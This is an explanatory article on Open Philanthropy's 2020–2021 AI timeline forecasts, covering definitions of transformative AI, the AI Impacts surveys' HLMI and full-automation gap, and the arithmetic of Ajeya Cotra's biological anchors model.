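# Open Philanthropy's 2020–2021 AI timeline reports and their different milestones

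## Why Open Philanthropy forecast AI, and the milestones involved

In 2020 and 2021, staff at Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organization, published several reports on when advanced artificial intelligence might arrive and how it might affect the world economy. The reports forecast different events. One estimated when AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, another estimated when computer programs would match people at nearly all mental work, and a third examined the growth rate of the whole economy. Later in 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then the organization's co-chief executive, put the results in a single table in *AI Timelines*, along with a survey of AI researchers about yet another event. He acknowledged in a footnote that the table was a simplification. How much the forecasts support one another depends on what each author meant by "advanced AI", and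 on whether the arrival of one kind implies the arrival of another.

### A grantmaker's interest in dates

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history, its staff worked mainly for Good Ventures (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and says it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

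Open Philanthropy's staff choose causes by importance (how many people or animals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little money others already spend on it) and tractability (how much a funder can achieve). The expected date of advanced AI affects how important and tractable they judge the cause to be. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky argued that a philanthropist should treat a development 20 years off as urgent, because new fields and institutions take about that long to grow. He would have kept the cause but given it lower priority if he had thought the chance of such AI within 20 years was negligible. The date also changed his mind about tractability, because he used to put weight on the argument that early safety research would be useless if AI methods changed beyond recognition before it mattered. That argument is weaker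 if advanced AI is 20 years away.

Five years later, Tom Davidson (2021) gave much the same reasoning in the Open Philanthropy report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He wrote that the organization wanted to know how far off such AI was, and that a working timeline helps it prioritize between causes.

### The 2016 definition and estimate

The term "transformative AI" (TAI) got its definition on 6 May 2016, when Karnofsky published *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In its rough form, TAI is AI that sets off a change in civilization at least as large as the one that farming or industrialization brought about. Because this leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which a technology satisfies by fitting any one of these descriptions:

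- AI systems could do, without human help, everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, and that technology goes on to drive a transition of this size.
- AI systems could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or over half of world wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
- A technology centered on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of the transition.

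TAI could be read in two ways from the outset, because the second description concerns what machines can do and the third concerns the effects they have had on the world. The second could be met before the economy had changed at all. Karnofsky wrote that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

He deliberately made the term broad enough to include an AI system that couldn't do most human jobs but might still speed up science enormously by reading the literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) draws a similar contrast with terms such as "artificial general intelligence", which it says imply that the systems to worry about are the human-like or very general ones.

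Readers often took the definition to mean something smaller than Karnofsky intended. In a later clarification, Open Philanthropy charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the industrial revolution had a far larger effect than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. A footnote explains that the change itself could come after the predicted period, as long as developments in AI had made it more or less inevitable by then, as the industrial revolution may have been by 1810.

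Karnofsky put the probability of TAI within the next 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would give a probability of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%. The 10% figure is therefore a lower bound, not his best guess at the whole distribution.

By his own account, Karnofsky had thin evidence for this forecast. He consulted a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, whose respondents gave a 10% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean), but he suspected that most of them had answered off the cuff. He also looked at estimates of when affordable computers would match the processing power of a brain, but thought they had very limited relevance to what AI could do. He was influenced most by a long series of discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three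 early-career researchers who were also his friends. With three others, they were drawing up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that humans could do and AI could not. The list was not obviously long, no problem on it clearly required decades of trial and error, and the group's combined views suggested a probability of 10% or more. Karnofsky acknowledged that the group was small and unrepresentative and that its document was unpublished, and he did not expect to convince outsiders.

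The year 2036 keeps appearing only because it is 20 years after Karnofsky's 2016 forecast. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explains in a footnote that he reported a figure for 2036 so that readers could compare it with Karnofsky's. By then "at least 10%" had become "more than 10%", which is a trivial difference, but the shorter window matters more. If the chance of TAI is the same every year and comes to 10% over 20 years, it comes to only about 7.6% over the 15 years from 2021 to 2036. So when Karnofsky repeated "more than 10% by 2036" in 2021, he was committing himself to a somewhat higher chance per year than his 2016 minimum.

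### The documents

The reports supplied what the 2016 post lacked, a case that strangers could inspect. Karnofsky recalled in 2021 that he and his colleagues had tried their ideas about AI and the coming century on AI researchers and economists, but could not state them crisply enough to give anyone a fair chance of refuting them. So they wrote the arguments out at length and, for most of the reports, commissioned outside reviews. In order of date, the documents are:

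- **2016–2017, the expert survey.** Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked machine learning researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The authors came from Oxford, Yale and the research group AI Impacts. They collected answers from 3 May to 28 June 2016, too late for Karnofsky's post to draw on them.
- **June 2020, the growth model.** Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted an equation with built-in random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, and projected it forward.
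- **2020, biological anchors.** Ajeya Cotra, in a draft report, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when someone could afford it. She drew on a report from the same year in which Joe Carlsmith estimated the computing power of the human brain.
- **March 2021, semi-informative priors.** Davidson asked what probability a person should give to artificial general intelligence knowing little more than how long researchers had tried, with what resources, and that they had not yet succeeded.
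- **June 2021, explosive growth.** Davidson examined whether economic theory and history rule out a tenfold rise in the growth rate of the world economy this century.
- **Later in 2021, the synthesis.** Karnofsky gathered the results on his blog, Cold Takes, and added probabilities of his own.

None of these reports is Open Philanthropy's official forecast. When the organization compiled its staff's main writings on AI in October 2024, it said that it had no "institutional view" and that its staff often disagreed.

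### The milestones

Five milestones recur in these documents. Three describe what AI systems can do, and two describe what happens to the world.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Kind | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Capability | Grace and colleagues |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Programs can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money | Capability | Davidson |
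| Transformative AI (TAI) | AI has an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution | Effect | Karnofsky; Cotra |
| Explosive growth | Gross world product (GWP), the world's total yearly output, grows by more than 30% a year | Effect | Davidson |
| PASTA | AI can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology | Capability | Karnofsky |

Grace and colleagues wrote "high-level" machine intelligence, but Karnofsky wrote "human-level" when describing their results. PASTA stands for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". The table lists TAI as an effect because of its rough definition and because Cotra tied it to growth of about 20–30% a year in world output. However, the detailed 2016 definition also allows AI to qualify by its capabilities. The definition of explosive growth does not mention AI, so equally fast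 growth from any other cause would count.

### Reading a probability "by" a date

Nearly all the forecasts are cumulative probabilities. "50% by 2060" means a 50% chance that the event happens in or before 2060, not that 2060 is the most likely year. Subtracting the probability for an earlier date from the probability for a later one gives the chance that the event happens between them. In 2021, Karnofsky gave TAI about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. That implies roughly a one-in-six chance that it arrives between those dates and a one-in-three chance that it arrives after 2100 or never.

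Researchers can ask people for such numbers by naming a probability and asking for the year, or by naming a year and asking for the probability. Grace and colleagues did both, found that the answers differed although the questions are logically equivalent, and averaged them. The numbers are degrees of belief, as Davidson says explicitly of his own. He adds that his are conditional on nobody having built AGI by the end of 2020. If AGI did arrive in 2030, that alone would not prove a forecast of 8% by 2036 unreasonable.

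### The floor rule

A train runs from London to Edinburgh by way of York. A passenger who thinks there is a 70% chance that it reaches Edinburgh by noon must think it at least 70% likely to reach York by noon, because it gets to York first. Her estimate for York could be 71% or 99%, depending on where she expects delays, so her estimate for Edinburgh is not enough to determine it.

The same holds for any two milestones. If reaching X guarantees that Y has been reached, then by any date Y is at least as probable as X. A forecast of X gives a floor for Y and no ceiling. (Read backwards, a forecast of Y gives a ceiling for X: a passenger who gives York 80% cannot give Edinburgh 90%.)

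The word "guarantees" is doing a lot of work here. Suppose the train sometimes takes a diversion, so that one in ten of those reaching Edinburgh by noon has bypassed York. The floor for York drops from 70% to 63%. In symbols, for any date *t*,

P(Y by *t*) ≥ P(X by *t*) × P(Y by *t*, given X by *t*),

and the floor equals the full forecast of X only when the last term is 1. The rule also binds one person's beliefs at a time. If a second passenger gives York only 50%, neither of them has made a mistake in logic. They disagree about the trains, and the first passenger's floor holds for the second only if he comes to share her view of Edinburgh. Reports by different authors, who used different methods, are in the position of the two passengers.

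Karnofsky already reasoned this way in 2016. He regarded Müller and Bostrom's milestone as mostly more restrictive than TAI, so a 10% chance of reaching it suggested at least about a 10% chance of reaching TAI. But he wrote only that a system meeting the stricter definitions would "likely (though not definitely)" be transformative, which puts the last term of the formula somewhat below 1. Grace and colleagues reasoned similarly about dates. Their definition was stricter than those in earlier surveys, so they concluded that the earlier surveys should, all else equal, have produced earlier dates.

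In 2021 Karnofsky extended the rule to his whole table. He wrote in a footnote that all its probabilities refer to something at least as capable as PASTA, so they should, if anything, underestimate the probability of PASTA. This seems plausible for HLMI, since machines that do every task better than people can also do research. It is harder to justify for explosive growth, because a growth rate is not a capability. The probability of explosive growth is a lower bound on the probability of PASTA only if nothing short of PASTA could make the world economy grow that fast.

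## The expert survey on human-level machine intelligence

The survey was the only forecast in Karnofsky's table from outside Open Philanthropy, though Open Philanthropy helped fund it. Its results depend heavily on wording. Researchers asked about every task gave machines even odds of outperforming people by 2061, while those asked about every occupation put the date at 2138.

### The respondents and the question

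Grace and colleagues invited 1,634 people who had published at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, in 2015 to complete a questionnaire that took about 12 minutes, and 352 (21%) responded. The invitation didn't mention the subject, so that people with strong views on the future of AI would be no more likely than others to respond. Respondents had fewer citations on average than a random sample of non-respondents (about 2,700 against 4,500), but neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI. Forecasts did differ by where respondents had studied. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, and those with undergraduate degrees from North America gave it the same chance within 74 years.

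The full question is in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* (ESPAI stands for Expert Survey on Progress in AI). It defines HLMI in terms of "every task" and asks respondents to disregard any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI could therefore arrive before any employer had replaced workers with machines.

Respondents also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This condition, which the 2017 paper doesn't mention, affects what the result means. Someone who expects HLMI in 40 years if research continues undisturbed, but fears a war that would stop it, should give a later date for HLMI without that assumption.

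### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability against time. Half the questionnaires asked for the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. The others asked for the probability that HLMI would exist within 10, 25 and 50 years.

Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. They used the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve starts at zero in the year of the survey and climbs toward 100%, and chose the version with the smallest total squared distance from the three answers. Finally they averaged the curves of all *N* respondents, year by year:

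F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The published "50% date" is the year in which this average reaches 50%. A gamma curve always approaches 100% over time, so the method cannot represent a respondent who thinks HLMI may never come.

The average can also differ considerably from a typical answer. For full automation of labor, the median respondent gave 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. The averaged curve reaches 10% after only 20 years, because a minority with early dates raises the average, and it reaches 50% after 122 years. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the fitting and the averaging both involve judgment calls. According to an automatically generated summary under *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post about his reanalysis, the median expert gives full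 automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Answers also depended on whether respondents had to name years or probabilities. In the 2016 data, those who named years gave HLMI dates about 29% nearer, according to the paper's regression. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger effect in the 2023 edition. People who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, compared with 34 years for people who named probabilities. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate answers.

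### Every task and every occupation

A smaller group of respondents in 2016 answered a question about full automation of labor instead of HLMI. An occupation counts as fully automatable when "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people, and FAOL is reached when this holds for all occupations. The two groups' averaged forecasts were:

| 2016 survey | 10% chance | 50% chance |
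|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 9 years (2025) | 45 years (2061) |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 20 years (2036) | 122 years (2138) |

These dates are in the wrong order. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could be left over. By the floor rule, FAOL should be at least as probable as HLMI by any date, so its 50% date should be no later. According to the LessWrong post *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, Katja Grace originally meant "task" so broadly that a whole occupation would count as one complicated task. On that reading, HLMI should, if anything, come after FAOL.

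The survey gave each participant a random subset of the questions, so the people who saw the FAOL question should have had much the same views, on average, as those who saw the HLMI question. Reasonable disagreement between individuals therefore doesn't excuse the difference in the two groups' answers. Some of the difference could be chance, since the FAOL group was small, but a gap of this size has appeared in every later edition, including ones with far more respondents.

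The forecasts depended much less on which experts were asked than on which question was used. In 2017 Toby Walsh asked specialists in AI and in robotics a nearly identical HLMI question, and their median dates were 2061 and 2065 respectively.

### Karnofsky's reading

Karnofsky took the survey to imply a probability of about 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, and said in a footnote that these figures are for HLMI. Alongside the figures, he noted that slightly different questions, which only a minority of respondents answered, gave much later dates.

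The FAOL answers would have given lower probabilities in this row. They imply about a 10% chance by 2036, half of what Karnofsky reported. They reach 50% only in 2138, so they imply a chance of less than 50% by 2100, whereas he reported more than 50%.

Karnofsky acknowledged the discrepancy and saw it as a sign that the respondents weren't thinking very hard about the question. Cotra had found a second inconsistency in the same data. The median answer for when machines would be able to replace AI researchers was around 2104, more than 40 years after the date for HLMI, even though machines that outperform people at every task must already outperform them at AI research.

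In 2016, 39% of respondents said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when HLMI or something like it would arrive, while 33% said "a little" or "very little". Even those who had thought about it a lot may not have had a settled probability for each of three dates before taking the 12-minute questionnaire.

But if the respondents were careless, their HLMI answers are suspect too. Nothing about the FAOL question suggests that they gave it less thought, and they arguably gave it more, because they had just been through several examples. Karnofsky partly allowed for this. He thought the survey was consistent with his own probabilities but possibly not very informative, and he argued against relying only on AI researchers for such forecasts. In his view, people who build AI systems understand part of the picture, much as solar energy companies understand part of climate change.

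### Possible causes of the gap

The earlier questions are an obvious possible explanation for the FAOL group's later dates. According to Grace and colleagues, respondents in this group in the 2023 edition first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last automated, and only afterward estimated a date for full automation. Many named work close to their own, and computing and mathematical jobs were the most common category. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has seen only the words "every task".

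The 2016 answers fit this explanation. That survey covered the same four occupations, and respondents put the automation of AI research between 80 and 124 years away, depending on where they had studied. After giving those dates, they could hardly put full automation at 45 years. Respondents educated in Asia were still slightly inconsistent, putting full automation at 104 years and AI researchers at 109. So the FAOL group's answers are fairly consistent with each other, and they conflict with the answers of people who never had to consider AI researchers separately. However, the order of the questions can't be the whole cause, because respondents gave a late date for AI researchers before they reached the FAOL question. Thinking about a particular difficult job seems to produce late dates by itself.

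Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues undisturbed. If they expected serious disruption, this would push the FAOL dates later, but they would have had to expect a great deal of it. Take the figures for 2036, which are 20% for HLMI and 10% for FAOL. If HLMI guarantees FAOL, then

P(FAOL by 2036) ≥ P(no disruption) × P(HLMI by 2036, given no disruption).

With 10% on the left and 20% as the last term, the chance of no disruption is at most 50%. For the condition to explain the whole gap, the average respondent would have had to think there was at least a 50% chance of a major setback to world science within 20 years. It seems unlikely that many machine learning researchers believed this in 2016, so the condition probably explains only a small part of the gap.

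Respondents may also have understood the two questions differently. Based on testing the questions, Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may have taken FAOL to require that employers actually use the machines, although the FAOL question also told them to think of feasibility. If so, part of the gap reflects a difference in the events respondents had in mind rather than a contradiction, but the written definitions don't describe that difference.

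Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. One way to find out would be to ask some respondents about particular occupations before asking them about HLMI. If their HLMI dates moved later, toward 2100, the occupation examples would be the main cause.

### The later surveys

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022) has the same HLMI definition and condition about scientific activity, so the changes over time are not due to a rewritten question.

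| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | about 700 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Other accounts give 2059 for HLMI in 2022, the figure before a small correction to the analysis, and 2136 for FAOL in 2016, apparently because the abstract of the 2017 paper rounds 122 years to 120.)

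The large change came between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. The survey had also grown from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found no sign that this made a notable difference. The dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Respondents expected most of those tasks within a decade, so the dates had less room to move. Still, the size of the difference suggests that forecasts about all human work are based much less on respondents' knowledge than forecasts about specific tasks.

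The most recent figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article by the Hungarian business news site Portfolio about the edition AI Impacts published in September 2026. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who published at the six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analyzed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. A Czech report by SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, also dates the survey to December 2024 and puts the response rate at about a tenth. The dates of 2042 and 2098 come from Portfolio's article.

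The survey results were published more than 18 months after the fieldwork. The survey team also thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Neither problem affects the survey's comparison between HLMI and FAOL, but both matter for judging what the field expects in late 2026.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts persists. Portfolio still finds its size unclear and says that differences in definition and wording may contribute. The gap is the smallest so far in years but has grown as a proportion. Respondents put FAOL 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016 (122 years against 45) and about four times as far away in 2024 (74 years against 18).

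### Which date to quote

People who want a single expert forecast usually take the HLMI date. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)*, a review of the field, gives 2047 as the 2023 survey's estimate and mentions full automation among the limitations of surveys. One reason to prefer the HLMI date is that more people answered that question in 2023 (1,714, against 774 for full automation). Another is that "every task" is closer to what people usually mean by human-level AI.

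Even so, "experts expect it by about 2060" does not describe what the 2016 respondents believed, whether HLMI and FAOL are the same event or different ones. If they are the same, the difference between their forecasts is an effect of wording, like the difference between fixing years and fixing probabilities. The researchers treat that difference by giving both versions equal weight. Doing the same with the 2016 HLMI and FAOL figures would lower Karnofsky's 20% by 2036 to about 15%, and his 70% by 2100 to less than 60%. If they are different events, the HLMI date is not a direct forecast of when machines could take over all jobs, which respondents think could be several decades later.

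In 2016, the answers to both questions gave a chance of roughly 10% or more by 2036, enough to match Karnofsky's own forecast for that year. Only the answers about tasks gave even odds by 2060. They were also the only ones to support the claim that such machines would probably arrive this century, until the 2024 edition, when the 50% date for FAOL also fell before 2100.

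## The biological anchors report and transformative AI

Unlike the survey respondents, who did not have to explain their dates, Ajeya Cotra built a model whose reasoning readers could examine. It used the human brain and other biological systems as reference points for the computation that training would require. Her best guess was about an 18% chance of TAI by 2036, 50% by about 2050 and 80% by 2100. Karnofsky summarized the report for lay readers in his Cold Takes post *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) and found it more informative than any other forecast of TAI.

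In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that introduced the 2020 draft, Cotra warned that her numbers were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to spread the graphs on social media.

### A tenfold rise in growth

Cotra's threshold for TAI is growth of about 20–30% a year in gross world product, which Davidson notes is roughly ten times the current rate. Software meets this threshold if it would cause that growth if people used it wherever that was profitable, so TAI could exist before the growth statistics changed at all. In the 2021 AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra explained that her proxy was the cost of training a single model that would bring about a transition like the industrial revolution if many copies were deployed everywhere.

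In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated that a transformative model trained in 2020 would have to make the world economy double by about 2024. She saw two ways for a model to do this. It could automate so many jobs that large parts of the economy began to run at the speed of AI workers. Or it could speed up research by much more than a factor of ten, so that some other powerful technology arrived within a couple of years and raised growth instead. Her examples include atomically precise manufacturing and "the strong version of AGI itself".

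So TAI can come before AGI in Cotra's scheme, and even help to produce it. She told AXRP that the model she had in mind was "not necessarily full blown AGI". But to automate jobs on that scale, it would still have to be a fairly close substitute for any human worker, able to learn on the job as efficiently as a person. To speed up research, it would have to be something like an automated scientist or engineer that could do the hardest parts of the work with very little human help, because human colleagues couldn't keep up. The job-automating model is close to AGI in Davidson's sense, and the automated scientist is close to PASTA.

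Cotra expected much less capable models to be useful too. She thought techniques very similar to those of 2020 could automate over 5% of the valuable work people do, such as customer service, scheduling and routine coding, or make it much more efficient. That would still fall well short of TAI.

### From a brain to a model

The calculation's basic unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Carlsmith had estimated how many FLOP a computer would need to perform each second to match the human brain. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its cells, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. After allowing for the computation each signal might represent, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough, given the right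 software.

Cotra also took 10¹⁵ as her central estimate for the brain, but she put a transformative model ten times higher, at 10¹⁶. She based this partly on a brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He found that artificial devices typically use 10 to 1,000 times more energy to run, and that their manufacturing costs compare even worse. She then used the ratio of computation to size in existing neural networks to estimate that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

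Running a model is cheap compared with training it. Cotra estimated the training cost with the formula

Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

where

- *F* is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time in which it handles about as much experience as a person does in a second;
- *H* is the "effective horizon length", roughly how many subjective seconds the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it is doing better or worse;
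- *P* is the number of parameters; and
- *K* × *P*^α is the number of such trials that training requires, with *K* at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8.

The horizon was the largest source of uncertainty in Cotra's forecast. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a research program might not get any for years.

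Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how inefficiently AI models learn. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet it was much less useful than a human in almost any job that involves language. She doubted that researchers could design by hand a training method that would make models learn as efficiently as people do. She thought they would more likely have to train a model to develop its own way of learning, which researchers call meta-learning. Natural selection gave animals this ability over many generations, each lasting months or years, so training a model to have it might require trials of similar length.

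Developers might also get by with shorter trials by having a model imitate experts, rewarding it for steps that human judges consider promising, or training it on short pieces of reasoning and then chaining these together. Some skills learned in short trials also carry over to longer tasks. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played whole matches well even though its horizon was only about two minutes, largely because its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

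By Cotra's formula, training a model somewhat smaller than a mouse brain to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million. Nobody had yet trained a model to do this, which could be seen as evidence against the approach, but Cotra thought it unsurprising given the high cost and the skill's low value.

### The six anchors

Cotra used six biological comparisons and gave each a probability of correctly describing how much computation transformative AI would have required with the methods of 2020.

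| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes between birth and age 32 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, trials of about 30 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, trials of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
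| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, trials of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because existing models need far more experience than people do. DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, had practiced for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. Even so, she thought this anchor unlikely to be right, because it implied a substantial chance that some company could already have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, and none had done so.

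Cotra applied the same reasoning to every anchor. She ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, the amount DeepMind had used for AlphaStar at a cost of about $1 million, and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to about 10²⁸ FLOP. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10% of its probability, and the others hardly changed.

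For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with about the nervous system of a tiny worm performing 10,000 FLOP per second, for about 10¹⁶ seconds. That totals 10⁴¹ FLOP, which she was fairly confident would be more than enough. By a similar count, the whole AlphaStar training run used less computation than animals did in one second of their evolution. Natural selection was also wasteful because it relied on enormous populations and very noisy evidence of which animals were fitter.

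For these reasons, she gave only a 10% probability that even the evolution anchor was too low. She could see a case for 25%, but not for 50% or more. She gave an 80% probability that the compute in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, though she could see how someone else might put that closer to one in three.

Cotra's weights rest on intuition rather than data, and she calls them debatable because intuitions differ from person to person. The way she combines the anchors is also a choice, as commenters noted under *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a forum post about David Roodman's review of the report. If a transformative model had to satisfy every anchor, the latest date would be the relevant one. If the anchors were independent measurements of the same quantity, the standard method would give more weight to the more precise ones and produce a narrower range. Cotra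 treats the anchors as rival hypotheses, so averaging them suits her question.

### From computation to a year

Almost none of this was affordable with the methods and prices of 2020, so Cotra projected three trends. She assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double every two and a half years, up to an admittedly shaky limit of about two million times the 2020 level by 2100. She expected better algorithms to cut the computation required by roughly a factor of ten each decade. She also expected the budget of the largest training run to reach about $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, until it reached a cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

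The report treats the chance that TAI has arrived by a given year as the chance that the largest budget that year would cover the cost of the computation TAI requires. Of the report's anchors, the medium-horizon anchor has the most weight.

1. **Trials.** With 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the model needs 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8, or about 650 trillion trials.
2. **Training computation.** Each trial lasts about 32,000 subjective seconds and each second takes 10¹⁶ FLOP, which gives about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra drew each input from a wide distribution instead of multiplying the central values, and her median was lower, at 3 × 10³⁴.
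3. **Cost in 2020.** At about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP costs $300 quadrillion, thousands of times the yearly output of the world.
4. **Cost in 2047.** By then a dollar buys about 1,800 times as much computation and the algorithms need about 500 times less of it. The cost has fallen to about $340 billion.
5. **Budget in 2047.** One percent of US GDP, growing at 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020, is about $470 billion. The model is affordable, as it would not have been in 2046.

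Cotra's program does this for the whole range of requirements rather than for one median, but the simple version shows how much each input matters:

| Change to the medium-horizon example | First affordable |
|---|---|
| No change | 2047 |
| Chips in 2020 are ten times cheaper | 2043 |
| The brain does a tenth as much computation | 2040 |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every year | 2037 |
| The horizon is short (about 30 seconds) | 2036 |

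A lower estimate of the brain's computation implies a smaller model, which also needs fewer trials to train. Cotra estimates that a tenfold change in the model's size changes the computation needed for training about a hundredfold. A large error in the price of chips moves the forecast date by only four years. Errors in the length of the trials or the speed of algorithmic progress, neither of which Cotra could look up, each move it by about a decade.

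### The results

In *Biological Anchors*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports Cotra's results as a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Other accounts give the median as 2050 or 2053. Some of the variation is rounding, and the draft was also changing. Rohin Shah warned in his Alignment Newsletter summary that his numbers might already be out of date. The three-year range is small compared with Cotra's own uncertainty.

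She also published a conservative and an aggressive version of the forecast, with inputs she considered defensible. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a forum post that checks Karnofsky's table against its sources, includes her probabilities for 2036.

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of TAI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Even odds by | about 2090 | about 2050 | about 2040 |

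Karnofsky's forecast of "more than 10% by 2036" agrees with the best-guess and aggressive versions of the model, but the conservative version gives only 2%. The model therefore supports his forecast only if one accepts inputs close to Cotra's preferred ones.

Cotra's probability of TAI by 2100 could not exceed 90%, however much chips improved or spending grew. She gave a 10% chance that training would require more computation than the evolution anchor, and she assumed that TAI would not arrive this century in that case.

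### From affordable computation to growth

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide to the report, describes the method as treating computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress. This replaces a vague question about TAI with one about a measurable quantity, but the answer gives a date for TAI only if several other assumptions hold.

Cotra's forecast assumes that a model with as much computing power as a brain could do transformative work if trained for long enough. She supports this by comparing AI models with animals. Her framework implied that the models of 2020 should have been substantially less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and she saw no obvious conflict with what they could do. This is a loose test because there is no agreed way to compare a language model with a bee. Her forecast also assumes that developers have the data and training environments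 they need. For example, a year-long trial of a scientist's skills requires an environment for the model to practice in, which more computation can't provide.

Someone must also train the model at about the time it becomes affordable. Cotra told AXRP that she used affordability as a proxy for the arrival of TAI, and that she wasn't claiming TAI would definitely come about in this way. TAI could arrive later than the proxy implies, because developers might need years of failed experiments after they can pay for the final run, or because governments might stop them. It could also arrive earlier, if several specialized systems together have a transformative effect before anyone can afford a single model that does so alone. Cotra's model has no term for either error, and the two needn't cancel out.

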